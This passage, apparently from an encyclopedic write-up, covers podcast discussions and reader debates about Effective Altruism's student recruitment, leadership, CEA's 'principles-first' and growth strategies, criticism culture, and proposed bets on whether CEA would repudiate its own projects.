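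The argument relies on the reader's assumption that most people stay at roughly the same point on that range. Another LessWrong commenter, making a separate point about culture, wrote that the same person will act on different values at Amazon, in Washington politics and at a global health charity. If that is right, a more conventional EA may also make its older members more conventional, including the careful reasoners.

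The reader was relaxed about EA partly because LessWrong still had higher standards, and said that a similar decline there would be much more worrying. They saw EA as the applied, "consumer facing" product of the rationalist movement, aimed at results more than at truth for its own sake. Telleen-Lawton's rule implies instead that whichever of the two communities handles more money and power has the greater need for integrity.

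Much of this matters little to people at the edge of the movement. The blog reader who gives mainly to GiveWell's recommended charities wrote that they had never been in EA's inner circle and cared more about its basic ideas than about its leadership or how the community works. They can keep giving the same way whether EA has a renaissance or collapses.

### The road map and the three "North Stars"

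Telleen-Lawton made more of his case in the second episode, *Can we rescue Effective Altruism?*. In *Austin Chen on “Winning” and SBF*, he later described that episode's road map as a sketch for "an EA Renaissance we would both endorse". Van Nostrand had given up on healing the movement, but the two could apparently still agree on what a healthy one would look like. The steps are in the recording and its transcript, but not in either host's post.

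The third episode began with the speakers comparing their guiding principles. Chen chose winning, Van Nostrand truthseeking and Telleen-Lawton "flow". The announcements do not define flow, but an older EA Forum comment by Telleen-Lawton suggests what he may have meant. He wrote that he tended to underperform in jobs that looked good on paper, including from an EA perspective, when the daily work did not excite him. He did better at work that excited him, and it led to even better jobs. He thought too much career planning could get in the way of finding such work.

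Chen later told LessWrong readers that the episode had focused on his stranger and more controversial choices. To make the case for winning from scratch, he would have pointed to the start-up investor Y Combinator, or to EA's greater success than the rationalists in recruiting smart young people. One reader doubted that rationalists undervalue winning, since the LessWrong writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had described rationality as "systematized winning". Chen's second example conflicts with Van Nostrand's view that EA's recruiting of students is one of its worst failings.

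Van Nostrand suspected the episode was really about how much risk is acceptable. Chen had invited controversial speakers to Manifest, and an EA Forum reader objected to how he talked about them. Chen had described one of them, Hanania, as having grown, citing his new support for animal welfare. The reader said this left out the racism at the centre of the controversy, including Hanania's past writing for white supremacist organisations, which he has since denounced. The reader also thought Chen's contrast between winning and standing up for what is right implicitly treated discussion of "human biodiversity", a term associated with claims about racial differences in intelligence, as a form of truthseeking.

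Chen agreed that the denunciation was probably a better example of growth. He said he knew almost nothing about human biodiversity, had invited the speakers to talk about other subjects, and was open to the criticism that he should have looked into the speakers more. The invitations are hard to defend as truthseeking in Van Nostrand's sense, since he had not examined the claims that made the speakers controversial.

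Chen thought people had "unwisely demonized" Bankman-Fried. Neither host accepted Chen's defence of him, though both said they were glad to have the debate in public. Telleen-Lawton's comment about FTX the previous October helps to explain why he was unconvinced. Chen wanted Bankman-Fried back at work, while Telleen-Lawton was still asking how EA could avoid producing another Bankman-Fried.

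## What readers disputed about recruitment, leadership and criticism

LessWrong readers replying to the first episode argued about how EA recruits students, who leads the movement, and whether criticising it achieves anything. They mostly did not discuss vegan advocacy.

### Recruiting students

On the recording, Van Nostrand said that recruiting college students responsibly is possible, but that EA's approach can't "filter and inform" them as healthy recruiting should. She thought it funnelled students into a movement where their naivety would hurt them, and that this was bad for EA too.

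Some former recruits have described something similar. In *University EA groups need fixing* (2023), Dave Banerjee, a former president of the student group at Columbia University, recalled winning approval in EA circles for saying that he cared about AI safety and the long-term future, but having to justify himself when he later had doubts. The head of CEA's university groups team replied that the team had been tracking these problems and that others had seen them too.

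Chen blamed slow feedback. A start-up founder works alongside new hires and soon learns whether they were good choices, but the CEA staff and student organisers who decide how EA recruits don't see what becomes of the people they bring in.

A commenter called Tsvi suggested a harsher explanation, that some recruiters don't care about outcomes and value growth for its own sake. Such a recruiter would rather turn two people into "zombies" than recruit one who keeps thinking independently. Chen was extremely sceptical and predicted that anyone who talked to an organiser would be too. Tsvi believed the hypothesis but conceded that testing it would take several long conversations, since a person who seems not to care may just be defensive or may never have heard the argument. Tsvi did not explain the evidence, saying that doing so would take substantial work.

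Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, thought the problem was values. He said many kind people in EA claim to value honesty but readily trade it for good publicity or for persuading more people to change careers. He thought this allowed student groups to work "like ponzi schemes", steering people into careers they would have refused if someone had told them candidly what was going on. He stressed that having bad values didn't make them bad people, because nobody can work out a whole culture alone. He didn't accept slow feedback as an excuse, since much of his own work gives him little feedback and he thought people in that situation rely largely on their values.

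Chen answered that values explained about a quarter of the difference between EA and the rationalists. He attributed the rest to systems, meaning how organisations are set up and how money and information move between them. Pace pointed out that Chen was explaining why the two movements differ in size, reputation and influence, while Pace was explaining irresponsible recruiting. They did not settle how much of the recruiting problem came from values and how much from systems.

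A later account from inside CEA offers some support to both. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026) says he ran CEA's grants for local groups from 2018 to 2021 and judged groups mainly by examples of members who had gone on to potentially impactful jobs, which he now thinks was a mistake. Organisers often gave members career advice, and the organisers' own funding could depend on what those members decided. So organisers did get feedback, but it rewarded the wrong thing. That fits Chen's general point about systems better than his specific point about delay. Pace could reply that people who cared more about candour would have spotted the conflict of interest sooner.

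hbesceli admits that he can't tell exactly what effect the incentive had. An organiser from Lund replied that their group had never focused narrowly on career changes, whatever might have brought in more money.

### Whether the picture was out of date

Cheng wrote in a personal capacity that Van Nostrand's description was fairly accurate for the period of FTX money but that much had changed since. She cited a piece on the pitfalls of running student groups by Jessica McCurdy, CEA's head of groups. She had helped run an introductory online course, where she thought the facilitators were careful not to be dogmatic, and had discouraged several young people from taking jobs at EA organisations. She described herself as "no expert" and said she had seen only a tiny fraction of the relevant information.

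Cheng also disputed a remark in the recording that EA was doubling with college students every two years. She said that EA last doubled between 2020 and 2022, before the slowdown, and that the marketing behind much of the 2022 growth was not aimed at students.

Cheng was right about the slowdown. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that engagement with CEA's programmes declined moderately for two years before rising by 20–25% in 2025. CEA sought this growth, making it the "cornerstone" of its strategy for 2025 and 2026, so Cheng's description of a slower, more careful EA soon became dated as well.

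The student numbers are still small. According to *CEA is growing again*, introductory courses at a pilot group of universities had 235 graduates in 2025, up from 113 the year before. Other groups in CEA's main support programme went from about 650 graduates to about 700. The combined total rose by a little over a fifth, well short of the pace needed to double every two years. CEA says it did not lower its standards to achieve this, but readers can't tell from a count of graduates whether anyone pressured the students or told them about EA's faults.

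Félix Dorn, a communications professional, replied to hbesceli that there was no point in giving newcomers an accurate picture of EA, "warts and all", because at that stage they only want to know whether it can help them have an impact. This is ordinary marketing advice, but it is close to what Van Nostrand meant by failing to inform recruits, since students need to hear about the faults before they commit.

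### Whether AI safety is to blame

Van Nostrand suspected that AI safety had "poisoned" EA, partly through recruiting. As far as she knew, the worst recruiting was for jobs in AI safety and in building up EA itself, which she thought mostly led back to AI safety. She added that earning to give (taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income) had been a more viable role in global development. If she is right, a movement focused on AI has more reason to ask students to work for the cause than to donate to it.

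Another reader agreed that AI safety was taking over too much of EA. They wanted it to be acceptable for people to "get off the crazy train" at different points, and thought too many were riding it "all the way into AI town". Pace objected strongly. He wrote that companies were spending billions on systems nobody understood. He expected AI to kill him and everyone he loved, so he found it frightening to see someone treat that belief as crazy by default. The reader replied that they were quoting a phrase and did not think working on AI was crazy.

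Pace's objection doesn't rebut Van Nostrand's criticism, since she considers AI safety EA's most important topic. People can recruit carelessly for a good cause, and may be more tempted to when they think time is short. Arden Koehler, a long-time EA, rejected hbesceli's claim that the movement is dying but agreed that shorter AI timelines had made people feel they had less time for debate and more need to act quickly. She thought this response was legitimate, but that it was reasonable to be sad about it.

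### Who leads EA

Van Nostrand's complaint about leaders follows from her complaint about recruiting. She wrote that EA had aggressively recruited people who wanted to follow. She respected followers, but thought a movement that seeks them out has a duty to lead them. On the recording, she said that nobody at the top of EA wanted the power. She also said that anyone who doesn't care about the leaders who can steer a movement isn't really part of it.

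Chen replied that he was "reasonably Catholic" despite knowing almost nothing about the Church's living leaders. Van Nostrand thought this made more sense for a Catholic, who has a much longer tradition to work within, though she also understood Catholicism to require submitting to a hierarchy. Chen suggested that EA elect a president who would answer to its members. Another reader expected bitter arguments over who could vote, and thought people with money or a large mailing list might be free to ignore the winner.

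Quirk gave a more troubling account from the board of Effective Ventures. After more than a year in what he called an influential role, he still did not understand how to use it to change EA. He could see the problems more clearly than before but not the solutions, and he wrote that "we're mostly working on stuff to stay afloat". Van Nostrand had described leaders who don't want power, but a greater willingness to lead would not fix Quirk's difficulty.

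Cheng said CEA was beginning to take more responsibility. It had previously seen itself as providing services to people in EA, but was moving towards "stewardship" of the movement under Zach Robinson, who became its chief executive in February 2024. For example, she felt freer to steer discussion on the Forum. A reader worried that this would turn EA into whatever CEA does, even though many people who share EA's principles don't know or care about CEA. Cheng agreed that the principles define EA and edited her comment to make this clearer. Van Nostrand's ideal movement would need less leadership because its members would be less dependent, but she didn't think EA was that movement.

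In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, Cheng (2026) writes that she had wanted to concentrate on good content from a small group of strong contributors. Instead, her team concentrated on growth in 2025, while staff time on the Forum fell from about five full-time positions to two. In 2026 the team mostly stopped focusing on growth, but staff time fell again, to about one and a half positions. Cheng also explained that hands-off management no longer suited the Forum because she no longer trusted the community to be good at correcting itself. Van Nostrand had made much the same complaint about EA as a whole two years earlier.

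### Does "principles-first" include honesty?

Robinson's *CEA will continue to take a principles first approach to EA* names four principles: scope sensitivity (caring more about larger effects), scout mindset (trying to see things as they are), impartiality and the recognition of trade-offs. A LessWrong reader objected that the list left out honesty and integrity, even though FTX had shown how much they matter. The reader also complained that the strategy neither rewarded people for upholding principles nor held anyone accountable for breaking them. CEA, the reader said, had appropriated the term "principles-first" for something that wasn't about principles. When another reader replied that Robinson's use of the term made sense, the critic answered that what mattered was whether the strategy was good, and doubted that relabeling CEA's existing work was a promising sign.

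Scout mindset covers part of what the critic wanted, since it means being honest with yourself. But a person can see a problem clearly and still hide it from others, so scout mindset is a poor substitute for honesty.

Both sides offered little evidence about CEA's conduct. One critic said the organisation had edited another group, Leverage Research, out of a photograph on its website, but then learned that the photograph had been on the website of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Cheng said Robinson had once suggested that she correct her public estimate of the Forum's staff costs because he thought it was misleading to leave out overheads. The correction made her team look less cost-effective, so the episode counts in his favour, but she acknowledged that it was only one data point.

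By 2026 the argument had moved on to CEA's strategy of "honest and positive" public messaging. hbesceli asked what CEA would do with true and relevant facts about EA that aren't positive. He also thought CEA treated FTX too much as damage to a brand. In his view, people had lost trust in EA partly for good reason, and better publicity can correct a misunderstanding but can't make an organisation more trustworthy.

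### Whether criticism changes anything

Quirk told Van Nostrand that her work had influenced people in EA leadership. He said he trusted many of those leaders and was sad that she didn't see them, and he suggested that they might not be at their best online and mostly lived outside the Bay Area. She replied that people near the leadership kept asking her either to assume that a skilled group with her values was working out of sight or to prove that it wasn't. She said she would love such a group to exist and respected its right to act without consulting her, but it could not expect her approval without showing her the evidence.

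Another reader thought Van Nostrand had misread Quirk, who had said only that her words were having an effect. This reader had taken three or four years to absorb Ben Hoffman's criticisms of EA, and had not ended up exactly where Hoffman wanted. If other readers take as long, Van Nostrand was judging her 2023 posts too early. Her demand for evidence was still reasonable, because Quirk had not named a decision that her writing had changed.

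The speakers had also treated the amount of anonymous criticism on the EA Forum as a bad sign, since critics on LessWrong use their real names or stable pseudonyms. Cheng suggested that the difference arose because EA has more large funders, its members tend to avoid risk, and LessWrong gives more social rewards for bluntness. She also thought the EA Forum was more welcoming to criticism of powerful people in the community, and she knew of no one who had suffered for signing their criticism. She offered to post concerns from her own account for people who were too scared to raise them.

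Her point about funders partly supports the original complaint, because people whose careers depend on a few grantmakers have a good reason to hide their names. hbesceli's post is a mixed example. He criticised CEA's central strategy from an established account, readers heavily upvoted the post, and McCurdy replied politely, asking for evidence of harm. But hbesceli had left CEA two months before publishing it.

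Some people think the Forum has too much criticism already. Buck, a long-time EA, told hbesceli that he avoided the site because it was "full of dumb criticisms and bitter, jealous people". Another user said they had barely seen any of this in more than five years of reading and asked for examples.

A LessWrong reader suggested that groups regularly spend at least five minutes listing the best arguments against their own mission, with members gaining status by improving weak arguments. Another reader doubted that this would bring out the criticism that matters, and cited an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Psychiatrists will happily discuss racism in psychiatry in general terms, but asking whether they should charge poor patients for missed appointments threatens their income and starts fights. Similarly, an EA group could debate its mission but never mention how it wins its grants.

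Cheng said Van Nostrand had stated her view of student recruiting as fact without looking for current information, often exaggerated, and rarely said how she might be wrong or how confident she was. She also said she couldn't find a clear core claim to respond to. She partly exempted the vegan advocacy post, and her criticism fits the recording better than it fits Van Nostrand's most careful writing. The criticism seems fair on recruiting, because Van Nostrand's reply offered no newer evidence.

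### The bets

Van Nostrand doubted that another comment would help if her existing writing had not, so she offered to bet that within three years a CEA representative would repudiate a major project from Robinson's tenure. She saw a pattern in which CEA starts something with good intentions, and a few years later people agree that it did harm. A representative then accepts the criticism but says that it happened under previous leaders and shouldn't count against the new ones, and CEA announces its next programme.

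Her second proposed bet was that the next few years would bring more posts like Banerjee's and *Bad omens in current community building*, this time about recruiting in 2024. *Bad omens* criticized EA's student outreach as too eager, in a way that recalled religious groups.

Cheng was willing to bet, but not on those terms. She felt "pretty clueless" about the first and knew too little about student recruiting to be surprised if the second came true. She also thought it reasonable not to hold new staff personally responsible for projects that ended before they arrived. She wasn't sure that she and Van Nostrand disagreed about anything, which a bet would require. The first bet would also have needed clearer terms, since people could disagree about what "major" and "repudiate" mean.

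The three years run until autumn 2027. As of December 2026, no CEA representative appears to have repudiated a major project from Robinson's time. hbesceli's regret about the grants fits the pattern Van Nostrand described, but he was judging work that ended in 2021, and he no longer spoke for CEA. His post doesn't win her the second bet either, because it says little about how student groups recruited in 2024.

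The growth strategy is the most obvious candidate for the first bet. Cheng was proud that her team had met its targets for 2025, but said it had come uncomfortably close to chasing the numbers at the expense of their purpose. Her criticism, which she wrote after leaving CEA, falls well short of rejecting the strategy. CEA still defends growth, although *Building sustainable momentum* sets a lower target of at least 10–15% for 2026 so that staff can improve the programmes first. Cheng expects the strategy from 2027 to give more attention to working out how to do the most good, as well as to getting people to act on it.

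In *Growing requires growth*, CEA's director of community growth announced their departure and advertised for a successor to oversee groups, courses, online work and events. In the pattern Van Nostrand describes, newcomers are usually the ones who admit that an earlier project was a mistake.
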